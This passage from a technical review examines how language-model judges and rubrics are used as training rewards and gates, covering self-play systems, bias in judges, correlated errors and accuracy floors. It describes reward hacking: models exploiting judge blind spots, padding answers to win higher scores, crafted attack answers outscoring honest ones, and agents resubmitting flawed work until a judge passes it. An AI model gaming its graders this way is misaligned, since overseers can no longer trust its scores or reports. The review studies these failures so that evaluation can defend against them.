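| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

False passes are the share of all criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected. Dropout reduced false passes but did not eliminate them, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half of the criteria were dropped. Peak scores hardly changed, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse, scoring 27.0%.

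Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. For the 8-billion-parameter models, it raised scores from the stronger judge by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

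Most of these comparisons rest on one training run each. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which the researchers trained twice with ordinary dropout at 50%. One run scored 26.2%, three points above the model trained without dropout and the largest medical gain in the paper. The other scored 23.1%, almost the same as without dropout. The differences in medicine may therefore be mostly due to chance, but the gains of six to seven points for the largest science model are harder to explain that way.

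The stronger judge also marked responses against rubrics, so the experiments show less exploitation of the training judge but don't show whether answers improved by a standard outside the rubric. Dropout only selects at random from the criteria a rubric already contains, so it can't help penalise an invented drug interaction if none of those criteria do.

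## When a model writes and grades its own rubric

In the rubric experiments so far, other models marked the work of the model in training, using criteria written by other models and sometimes by physicians. In self-play, one model writes the task, attempts it, writes the rubric and marks the attempts. This brings back the main danger of majority voting, that a model may reward mistakes it can't recognise.

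Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried self-judging in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). As Chu, Jeon and colleagues describe the method in *J-Zero* (2026), the model scores its own answers to prompts from an existing dataset, then trains to prefer its highest-scoring answer over its lowest. They warn that this can reinforce the judge's biases. For example, if a model overrates confident answers, it trains to prefer them and becomes more confident. In several systems from 2026, the model also writes the tasks. These systems differ mainly in where they get information that the answering model doesn't already have.

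### How SCOPE hides a document from the solver

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses one starting model in three roles. The Challenger writes tasks and the Solver attempts them, and training changes both. The Judge is a frozen copy of the starting model.

The Challenger starts from a Wikipedia article and a task type, which can be a long-form question, a summary, a plan or a formal piece of writing. It runs one to three searches for related facts, then writes a task that requires those facts without revealing them. One article was about El Faro, a cargo ship that sank in a hurricane in 2015. In the first iteration, the Challenger wrote a question about which hurricane sank the ship and how many crew members died, both of which the article answers. By the third iteration, it had looked up the accident investigation and wrote a question about whether the sinking was an unavoidable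 result of the storm or a preventable failure.

The Judge then checks whether a researcher could identify the people, places and works from the task's wording alone, and whether the task relates to the article. If the task passes, the Judge reads the task and the documents and writes three to five criteria, each a single sentence. The Solver sees only the task and makes eight attempts, using its own searches. For each attempt, the Judge marks each criterion as met or not met. All criteria have equal weight, so an attempt's rubric score is the share of criteria it meets.

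The Challenger's difficulty reward follows the same curve as Agent0's curriculum reward, but it uses the average rubric score of the eight attempts instead of self-consistency. It is highest when that average is 0.5, which can happen even when all eight scores are the same. If a rubric has four criteria and every attempt meets the same two, the Challenger earns the full difficulty reward, but the Solver can learn nothing from the identical scores. Chu and colleagues avoid this in J-Zero by choosing the tasks on which the scores vary most.

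Kwan and colleagues keep tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8 and train the Solver on them with GRPO. Besides the rubric score, the Solver receives small rewards for following the required format and for searching. A length penalty leaves the rubric score unchanged for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and multiplies it by a shrinking factor for longer ones, down to 0.05 at 2,048 tokens. At 1,536 tokens the factor is 0.525, so an answer that meets 80% of the criteria scores 0.42, less than a short answer that meets half of them. Each role trains for 20 steps per iteration, and the main runs have three iterations.

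### What the frozen judge and the document add

When a model trains on its own majority votes, the standard for a correct answer changes as the model changes. Once most of its answers are 0, training treats 0 as correct. SCOPE's Solver can't change the standard in this way because the Judge's weights stay fixed. But freezing the Judge also preserves its blind spots, which the Solver shares at the start of training.

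The document supplies facts that neither role needs to know beforehand. In one task, the Solver had to summarise how David Tuckman came to plan an arena and a basketball team in Bellevue, Washington. An eight-billion-parameter model used the article to write a criterion requiring the response to say that Tuckman bought the franchise in 2003 for $125,000. If the Solver invents another price, the Judge can reject it by comparing the two numbers. Under majority voting, ten attempts that agreed on the invented price would all earn the full reward.

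Kwan and colleagues express this advantage as conditional mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another when a third is already known:

$$I(\mathcal{G};\, d \mid q) > 0$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the rubric, d the document and q the task. The quantity is above zero when the rubric depends on details of the document that can't be inferred from the task. The Solver has to find those details by searching.

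The protection covers only what the criteria mention. The Judge's prompt contains the task, the response and one criterion, but not the document, so a false claim that no criterion covers doesn't lower the Solver's score. The model is also prompted to write only positive criteria, so the rubrics mostly reward including things, the same imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues suspected of lowering answer quality. A criterion may also require a detail that the task never asked for, such as the price, and a good summary that omits it then loses a mark.

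SCOPE is "data-free" in that it requires no human-written tasks or reference answers. It still depends on Wikipedia, so people outside the training loop wrote the facts that make its rubrics useful.

### What SCOPE gained and which safeguards it needed

The table gives average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, which cover tasks such as research reports, planning, health advice and creative writing. The last column gives scores for the same models when trained on about 9,000 prompts from existing collections.

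| Starting model | Before training | After SCOPE | After training on collected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

The language model GPT-5.4-mini scored these benchmarks. It took no part in the training, so the Solver couldn't learn its preferences directly, but it may share some of them with the Judge. The runs in the last column used the same frozen Judge to mark answers, so the comparison tests whether a model can supply its own tasks and rubrics, but not whether it can replace an outside grader.

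Part of the gain probably came from the models learning to search over several turns in the required format. Qwen3-8B gained 2.0 points in the first iteration, when it learned this format, and 3.4 in the next two.

Kwan and colleagues removed the safeguards one at a time on Qwen3-8B. Without the task checks, the average ended at 37.4, slightly below the untrained model's 37.7. The Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article but still produced middling rubric scores. Without the length penalty, the average fell to 32.8. The Judge tended to score longer answers higher, so the Solver lengthened its answers and shortened its reasoning to make room, until training collapsed. Both versions stayed close to the full system through the second iteration, so a shorter trial would have missed both failures.

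The Challenger also had to keep learning. When the researchers froze it after the first iteration, the tasks became too easy for the Solver, whose average rubric score rose to 0.71, and the benchmark average reached only 40.5.

### Writing the rubric and marking it

The Judge writes the rubrics and marks the answers, and Kwan and colleagues tested these jobs separately with Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the model that marked the answers moved the benchmark average by only 0.7 points. Using the 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using the largest model raised it by only 0.5.

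The rubrics for the arena task suggest why. The smallest model's rubric required a response that "identifies key events and motivations", which almost any answer on the topic could satisfy. The 8-billion-parameter model's rubric required the response to mention the $150 million project, the 2001 proposal and the price of the franchise. Specific criteria like these separate good answers from vague ones and are easier to grade, so a small grader may do well partly because the rubric leaves it little to decide.

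This doesn't show that grader accuracy is unimportant in general. The comparison covered only the 20 Solver steps of the second iteration, while Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge produced real improvement for at least 200 steps before quality declined.

### POP and the use of extreme scores

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) presents POP, a method that also starts from a document, such as a medical article for health questions or a book abstract for creative writing. The model writes a question and a reference response, then samples 32 answers without seeing the document. It reads the document again, along with the reference response and some of the answers, and writes up to five weighted criteria. Where the document contains a definite answer, the model copies that answer into the criterion. It then gives each sampled answer 0,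 1 or 2 points per criterion and takes the weighted average.

SCOPE's GRPO updates use the score of every attempt. POP keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trains on that pair with DPO, with the higher-scoring answer preferred. It discards pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, so that a difference in length isn't treated as a difference in quality. The model trains on these pairs for a single pass, and the judge never scores answers from a model already trained on its scores.

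To test how reliable the pairs were, Huang, Chou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write its own rubrics and rank the same answers to health questions. Across all the answers, its ranking and POP's agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.34. But GPT-4o-mini ranked POP's preferred answer at least as high as the rejected one in 85% of pairs. Without the document, the figure was 82%, so most of the reliability came from pairing the best- and worst-scored answers. Training on random pairs from the same scored answers also worked less well than training on the best and worst.

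GPT-4.1-mini examined 453 of the criteria and found no fault in 85% of them. About 7% were vague, and about 3% contradicted the document. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose to 90% when GPT-4o-mini replaced the model as rubric writer, and to 93% when it replaced the model as grader. This seems to conflict with SCOPE, where the rubric writer mattered more. But GPT-4o-mini also produced the grades used for the reference ranking, so its grades were likely to agree with that ranking whichever rubric it used.

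POP's gains were smaller than SCOPE's:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Instruction-tuned version, before | Instruction-tuned version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (500 questions) | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| IFEval | 31.8 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |

IFEval is the most objective of these tests, because a program checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. But plain fine-tuning of the base model on POP's reference responses did slightly better there, scoring 37.5.

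### Replacing the judge with a hint

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a rubric nor a judge. A Proposer writes a question and a hint, and a Generator answers the question once without the hint and once with it. DPO then trains the Generator to prefer the answer it gave with the hint.

The Proposer earns a reward when its hint makes the Generator's original answer less probable. For an original answer a with T tokens, a question q and a hint h, the reward is

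$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_G(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})}{\pi_G(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})}$$

δ measures only how much the hint changes the probability of the Generator's answer. G-Zero argues that δ is large only when the question is hard for the Generator and the hint adds something it didn't know. But a hint to answer in verse would also make a prose answer much less probable, whether or not verse suited the request. G-Zero doesn't check that the answer with the hint is better, and its theoretical guarantee assumes that it usually is.

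To limit obvious abuses, the method deducts 0.03 from the Proposer's reward for every 100 characters by which a hint exceeds 200, and it also penalizes repeated questions. A 400-character hint therefore reduces the reward by 0.06, about the average δ in the final training data. The Generator then trains only on pairs in the lower half of δ values, partly because a large change may mean that the hint gave away the answer. As a result, the Proposer earns the most for hints whose answers the Generator is least likely to train on.

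After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the training questions were requests for advice, writing or other open-ended help, but only the Llama model improved on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. Its win rate rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while the Qwen model's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. Qwen's clearest gain was on AIME 2025, where its score rose from 7.2% to 12.4%.

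J-Zero keeps a judge and retrains it each round. Chu and colleagues base the training labels on two assumptions rather than on the judge's own scores. The first is that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. The second is that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. Both assumptions are plausible, but assembled answers may also tend to be longer, and the judge could learn to prefer longer answers.

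On open-ended benchmarks, J-Zero beat baselines including R-Zero and G-Zero by an average of 8.0 points. It kept improving for at least ten iterations, while the baselines declined after two. But its judge began as an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model, so some of its ability to judge came from outside J-Zero's own training.

| System | What decides which answer is better | Information the answering model lacks | Main safeguards |
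|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | A frozen copy of the starting model, using a rubric | A document and search results | Task checks and a length penalty |
| POP | The starting model, using a rubric | A document | Pairs of extreme scores, similar lengths, one pass of training |
| G-Zero | A fixed rule that the answer with a hint wins | A hint from another model | Penalties on hints, removal of pairs with large δ |
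| J-Zero | A reward model, retrained each round | What the reward model learned earlier | Labels that don't come from the judge's scores |

### When the rubric rewards an invented answer

A model can write a bad rubric even when it has the right document. *ImpossibleRubrics* tests this with 169 tasks in which the evidence doesn't support the kind of conclusion the question demands, so the honest response is to explain why it doesn't.

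A model receives the question and a small set of documents and writes a 100-point rubric. Nothing in its prompt suggests that the question can't be answered. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, reads the rubric and writes an attack, which is whatever answer it expects to score highest. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to grade the attack and a prepared honest answer. Claude Opus 5 then compares the attack with a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must contain and what the evidence rules out. The rubric fails if the attack violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

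In one task, the documents reported no trials of whether the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19 infection, and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. The task required a single probability that ivermectin prevents these outcomes, without hedging. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 20 points for answering 0.0% on prevention, on the grounds that no trials existed, which mistook a lack of evidence for evidence of no effect. The attack answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents supported no estimate, scored 36.

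Across 150 tasks and eleven rubric writers, the share of rubrics that failed ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. Failures were concentrated in certain kinds of task. Rubrics from three Claude models failed on 52% to 60% of tasks with insufficient evidence, but on none of the tasks whose question had a false premise.

On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers failed on 64% of them, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven models did no better. Detailed criteria may have shown the attacker exactly which false claim to make. Rubrics that the researchers derived from the certificates never failed, but the same certificates defined what counted as a violation, so this result partly followed from the setup.

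An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate on the hard tasks fell from 67% to 49%, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 36% to 22%, although the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

All these rates depend heavily on which model checks for violations. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, the failure rate on the hard tasks was 33% when Claude Opus 5 was the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-Sol. The overall range of 8% to 26% therefore applies to only one set-up and could be much higher with another checker.

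The rubrics did better without an attacker. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 of the hard tasks without seeing the rubric. On five tasks, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have picked out an honest one. On the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. Training lies somewhere between these two tests, because a policy doesn't read the rubric but can, over many updates, learn what the rubric rewards.

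*ImpossibleRubrics* studies rubric writing, not a complete self-play system, but its results apply to a weakness in SCOPE. SCOPE checks whether a task is identifiable and relevant, but not whether there is enough evidence to answer it. If the Judge wrote a criterion like the one about ivermectin, that criterion would reward the Solver for inventing a figure.

### Judges that favour their own answers

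A judge may also be too generous to answers that it wrote itself. To measure this, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, calculated the ratio

$$\frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average false-pass rate on answers from unrelated models}}$$

Both rates count only criteria that the answers really failed. If a judge wrongly passes its own answers on 6% of these criteria and other models' answers on 4%, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient towards its own and other models' answers has a ratio of 1.

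The researchers first used criteria that a program can check, so they knew the right verdicts. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two differed clearly from it. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts there were 97% accurate, so its high ratio probably reflects a very low rate of false passes for other models. Still, the result shows that an accurate judge can make most of its mistakes in its own favour.

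No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. Other judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick (with a ratio of 0.71), were harder on themselves than on unrelated models. Criteria that describe faults or concern communication were especially vulnerable to self-preference. Combining the verdicts of several models reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

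Hiding who wrote an answer does little to reduce a model's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. Seven of the eight still favoured their own answers without a rubric. Judges also favoured answers from related models about as much as their own. The bias therefore seems to come more from a preference for certain kinds of answer than from recognising the author. A frozen judge would probably also favour a Solver that descends from the same model.

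If the Judge is equally generous to every attempt, training that only compares attempts with each other is unaffected. GRPO, for example, compares one model's attempts at the same task. If the Judge adds 0.2 to every attempt's rubric score, the group's average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages don't change. POP's choice of the best and worst answers wouldn't change either. But a preference that varies among the attempts would bias training towards those whose scores it raises most. This follows from the formulas. Neither study of self-preference measured it in training.

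Even if a model inflates every score equally, the inflation matters when a system uses the absolute score. In SCOPE, it would change which tasks earn the Challenger a high reward and which pass the filter. In POP, the model gave its own answers an average of 1.23 out of 2, while GPT-4o-mini, a stronger grader, gave them 0.95 using the same rubrics. The inflation was greatest among answers that the model rated above 1. A developer who accepted every answer the model scored at least 1 would accept many that GPT-4o-mini would reject.

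### How far self-judging has worked

SCOPE's results on questions with short, known answers are the best evidence in its favour. Although SCOPE trained only on open-ended tasks, the average score on seven short-answer benchmarks rose from 45.9 to 59.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 54.0 to 61.8 for Qwen3-8B and from 40.0 to 49.2 for OLMo-3-7B. A language model also marked these answers, but its stylistic preferences matter less when a question has a definite answer. Better use of search explains part of the gain. Kwan and colleagues found that replacing either the first-iteration Solver's searches or its writing with the third-iteration Solver's improved the results.

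Self-judging also did fairly well compared with judging by larger models. DR Tulu, another system built on Qwen3-8B, used GPT-4.1 to write rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini to grade answers. It averaged 44.1 on the open-ended benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for SCOPE, but the two systems differed in too many other ways for a controlled comparison. In POP, replacing the model's own rubrics and grades with GPT-4o-mini's didn't significantly improve the HealthBench score.

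The runs were short, however. When Kwan and colleagues extended SCOPE to six iterations, Qwen3-8B kept improving and reached 44.8, but six iterations is only 120 Solver steps, and the gain per iteration shrank from 2.0 points to 0.4. In the rubric experiments with planted biases, the most damaging behavior appeared only after more than 450 steps.

Huang, Chou and colleagues also compared POP's rankings with rankings based on criteria written by physicians. For 4,096 HealthBench questions, they had the model write its own rubrics without any document, and GPT-4o-mini marked the same answers against the physicians' criteria. The preferred answer ranked at least as high as the rejected one in 79% of pairs, but the correlation over all the answers was only 0.27. About one pair in five therefore trained the model to prefer the worse answer. Training on all the pairs may still improve a model on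 balance, but the low correlation is a more serious problem for methods like GRPO, which learn from small differences between scores as well as large ones. Huang, Chou and colleagues expect a stronger judge to help those methods much more than it helped POP.

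## Testing a rubric judge before its scores decide anything

Huang, Chou and colleagues could check POP's rankings only because physicians had written separate criteria for the same questions. A developer whose model writes and applies its own rubric usually has no such criteria to compare against.

An independent floor is a minimum accuracy that a judge must reach before anyone uses its scores as a reward or a gate, measured on evidence that neither the judge nor the model it judges produced. A developer who replaces a majority vote with a judge, then trusts the judge because it gives the same verdicts every time, is again relying on a model's agreement with itself.

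### Why stable verdicts aren't enough

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, asked 21 judges to choose the better response in each of a set of pairs. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave the most repeatable verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, a preference for a response because of where it appears in the prompt. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from half by 19 percentage points. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would contain no information about quality.

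The same gap appears when judges score single responses. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored each response three times against one rubric. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less closely than Qwen's.

Agreement between judges has the same weakness. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people rate legal reasoning about human-rights cases. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). Because the people agreed so little, their average is noisy, and even an excellent judge would have correlated with it only moderately. Still, the models' agreement with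 each other wasn't evidence that they had matched human judgement.

Consistency is a useful first test because a judge whose verdicts change from run to run can't be accurate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes first checking whether a judge's scores stay stable when the prompt is reworded, and comparing the judge with human raters only if it passes. A developer can reject an unstable judge this way before paying for any human labels.

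### What the evidence must be independent of

The evidence used to test the judge must be independent of the policy, whoever wrote the rubric, and the source material that both the policy and the judge have seen.

If the policy or a closely related model supplies the labels for testing the judge, any mistake it shares with the judge looks like a correct verdict. SCOPE's frozen judge has this risk because it starts from the same weights as the Solver.

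A rubric's author knows what each criterion was meant to cover and may read that meaning into a response. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoided this by using three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics. They marked 159 responses without seeing each other's verdicts or the automated grader's. Rubric authors are also unlikely to notice what their rubric leaves out, so experts need to judge some responses as a whole, without the rubric.

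Errors from shared source material are easier to overlook. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, three different checkers examined the same 45 attacks, and the second and third flagged all 15 that the first had flagged. All three worked from the same certificates, so their agreement doesn't show that the certificates were right. An early certificate allowed the flat answer that vitamin D doesn't reduce mortality, although the evidence was too weak to settle the question. Until the researchers corrected it, every checker that followed it faithfully would have accepted the same unsupported claim. The experts who label test cases should therefore be free to consult sources that neither model has seen.

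### Errors that models from different companies share

Using another company's model as the judge makes it less independent than it seems to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

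Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This understated the accuracy of stronger models and overstated the accuracy of weaker ones, because mistakes the weaker models shared with the judge counted as correct. A policy in training is often weaker than its judge, so shared errors would tend to raise its score.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect when judges marked written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a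 separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. These models are now old, but if the trend has continued, newer judges are less independent of each other.

Shared errors also limit what a panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

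Here k is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, nine judges count as nine votes. If the judges always make the same errors, they count as one. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and used the majority label of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives

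$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the errors are debatable. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on RewardBench, where each pair of responses has a fixed correct choice. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

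A panel can still be useful when its judges make similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked e-commerce labels with 21 combinations of model and prompt. It estimated that they were worth 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a smaller difference between same-family and cross-family correlations, and the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. The choice of judges also affects the verdict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favoured responses from their own family. A panel therefore has to pass the same test against outside evidence as a single judge.

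### Agreement that a useless judge can reach

Raw agreement with experts is a poor measure for the floor. Suppose experts consider 80% of responses good and a judge passes everything. The judge agrees with the experts 80% of the time without distinguishing good work from bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

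$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance agreement is the probability that the two verdicts would match if they were unrelated. Here it is 1 × 0.8 for both "pass" plus 0 × 0.2 for both "fail", which is 0.8, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.

The example is close to real data from HealthBench, whose developers collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 77% of these verdicts were passes. A judge that passed everything would agree with 77% of the verdicts, but its macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight, would be only 43.5 out of 100. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's original grader, had a macro-F1 of 70.9.

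Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human preferences. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, accounts for only part of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51, but if chance agreement were one third, as they estimate, its kappa would be 0.77. They left human ties out of the raw figure but apparently not out of kappa, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. On RewardBench, which has no ties in its labels, the average gap was about 10 points. Reports that give both measures should calculate them on the same cases.

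Kappa also treats a false pass and a false rejection as equally bad, so a gate needs a separate figure for false passes. In the judge comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, the columns for agreement, false passes and false rejections add up to 100%, so "false positives" there means a share of all verdicts, not of the criteria that responses failed. In medicine, responses failed roughly 75 of every 100 criteria, so dividing the published figure by 0.75 gives an approximate false-pass rate. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated this way, and the last row is a hypothetical judge that rejects everything.

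| Judge | Agreement with the panel | False passes among all verdicts | False passes among failed criteria | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 6% | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 6% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 10% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 14% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 49% | 0.31 |
| Rejects everything | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The hypothetical judge is useless, even though it agrees with the panel more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B does and never gives a false pass. Converting false passes from a share of all verdicts to a share of failures also depends on how many criteria the responses fail. If responses failed only 10 of every 100 criteria, a judge with false passes on 4.4% of all verdicts would have passed 44% of the failures. Because the standard here is a panel of models, these figures can help a developer choose a judge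 but can't establish an independent floor.

### Setting the floor with expert labels

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* provides an example of a floor. It accepted its automated grader if the grader's macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if the grader's 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. Tying the floor to expert performance makes sense because experts don't match the majority label perfectly either. But the second condition makes it easier for a poor judge to pass on a small test, because the interval widens as the developer labels fewer cases. Requiring the lower end of the interval to reach the floor would be safer.

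How a judge compares with physicians on HealthBench depends on the sample. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, on the full set of physicians' verdicts. The model scored 69.8, while physicians measured against each other scored 67.2. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, tested model graders on 52 of the English cases. They scored between 66.7 and 67.4, while the physicians scored 72.8. A developer should therefore measure the judge and the experts on the same cases and in the same way.

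General benchmarks can't replace cases from the task itself. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, whose labels are based on correctness instead of preference. They recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order of responses, repeating each test at least three times, using at least two contrasting benchmarks, and checking the position bias of any judge that looks very consistent. They didn't test whether judges that meet these conditions provide better rewards.

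The failures in rubric training suggest further steps for a judge that will supply a reward or control a gate: testing it on known-bad cases, setting separate limits for serious errors, using vetoes, retesting it on the trained policy, and referring cases to people. This combination is inferred from separate findings, and researchers have not tested it as a whole.

### Known-bad cases and separate limits

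A random sample of responses may contain few serious errors, so the test also needs cases that experts have confirmed to be unacceptable. Suppose a judge rejects all 150 such cases. If it passes unacceptable responses at a rate f, its chance of rejecting all 150 is $(1-f)^{150}$, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.02. The test therefore rules out false-pass rates above about 2% with 95% confidence. A single false pass would raise that bound to about 3%. With only 30 cases and no false passes, the bound would be about 9.5%.

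The bound applies only to the kinds of bad response in the test. If ten of the 150 cases contain dangerous advice and the rest have minor faults, a perfect result shows only that the false-pass rate for dangerous advice is probably below 26%. Serious errors therefore need their own test cases and false-pass limit. A developer might tolerate a 10% false-pass rate for missing background information but not for a wrong dose.

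Developers can make many of these cases by editing good responses, for instance by changing a number, inventing a source or deleting a warning. An expert then only has to confirm that the edit makes the response unacceptable. The certificates in *ImpossibleRubrics* list other patterns to copy, such as piling up citations and applying a result from one subgroup to everyone. The test should also include answers that a strong model wrote to exploit the rubric, and bad answers with a feature that may raise their scores, such as the self-praise in Wang and colleagues' planted-bias experiments.

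Good answers that resemble bad ones are just as necessary, because a judge that rejects everything never passes a bad answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* includes 48 answerable questions, 36 of which resemble its unanswerable ones. Each comes with a correct answer, a confident wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal. A judge that has learned only to favour caution would wrongly accept the refusals.

The limit also has to allow for repeated attempts. Suppose an agent can resubmit rejected work and the judge gives bad work a false pass 10% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad submissions passes is

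$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If a judge passes 10% of faulty submissions and its verdicts are independent, an agent that can submit faulty work ten times has a 65% chance of getting it passed at least once. With a 2% false-pass rate, the chance is still 18%. The verdicts may not be independent, however. A judge that always gives the same response the same verdict would keep rejecting an unchanged submission it had rejected once. But an agent that revises its work in response to the judge's comments, without fixing the real fault, could have a better than 65% chance at the 10% rate. A gate should therefore limit resubmissions or refer the work to a person after a few rejections.

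### Requirements that need a veto

A weighted sum can hide a serious fault even when the judge scores every criterion correctly. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and one of them prohibits fabricated facts, a response with a fabricated fact can still score 0.9 by meeting the other nine. A gate that accepts scores of 0.8 or more would let it through.

Making that criterion a veto prevents this. If R is the ordinary rubric score, V is the set of essential requirements, and $g_k$ is 1 when the response meets requirement k and 0 when it doesn't, the score becomes

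$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \prod_{k \in V} g_k$$

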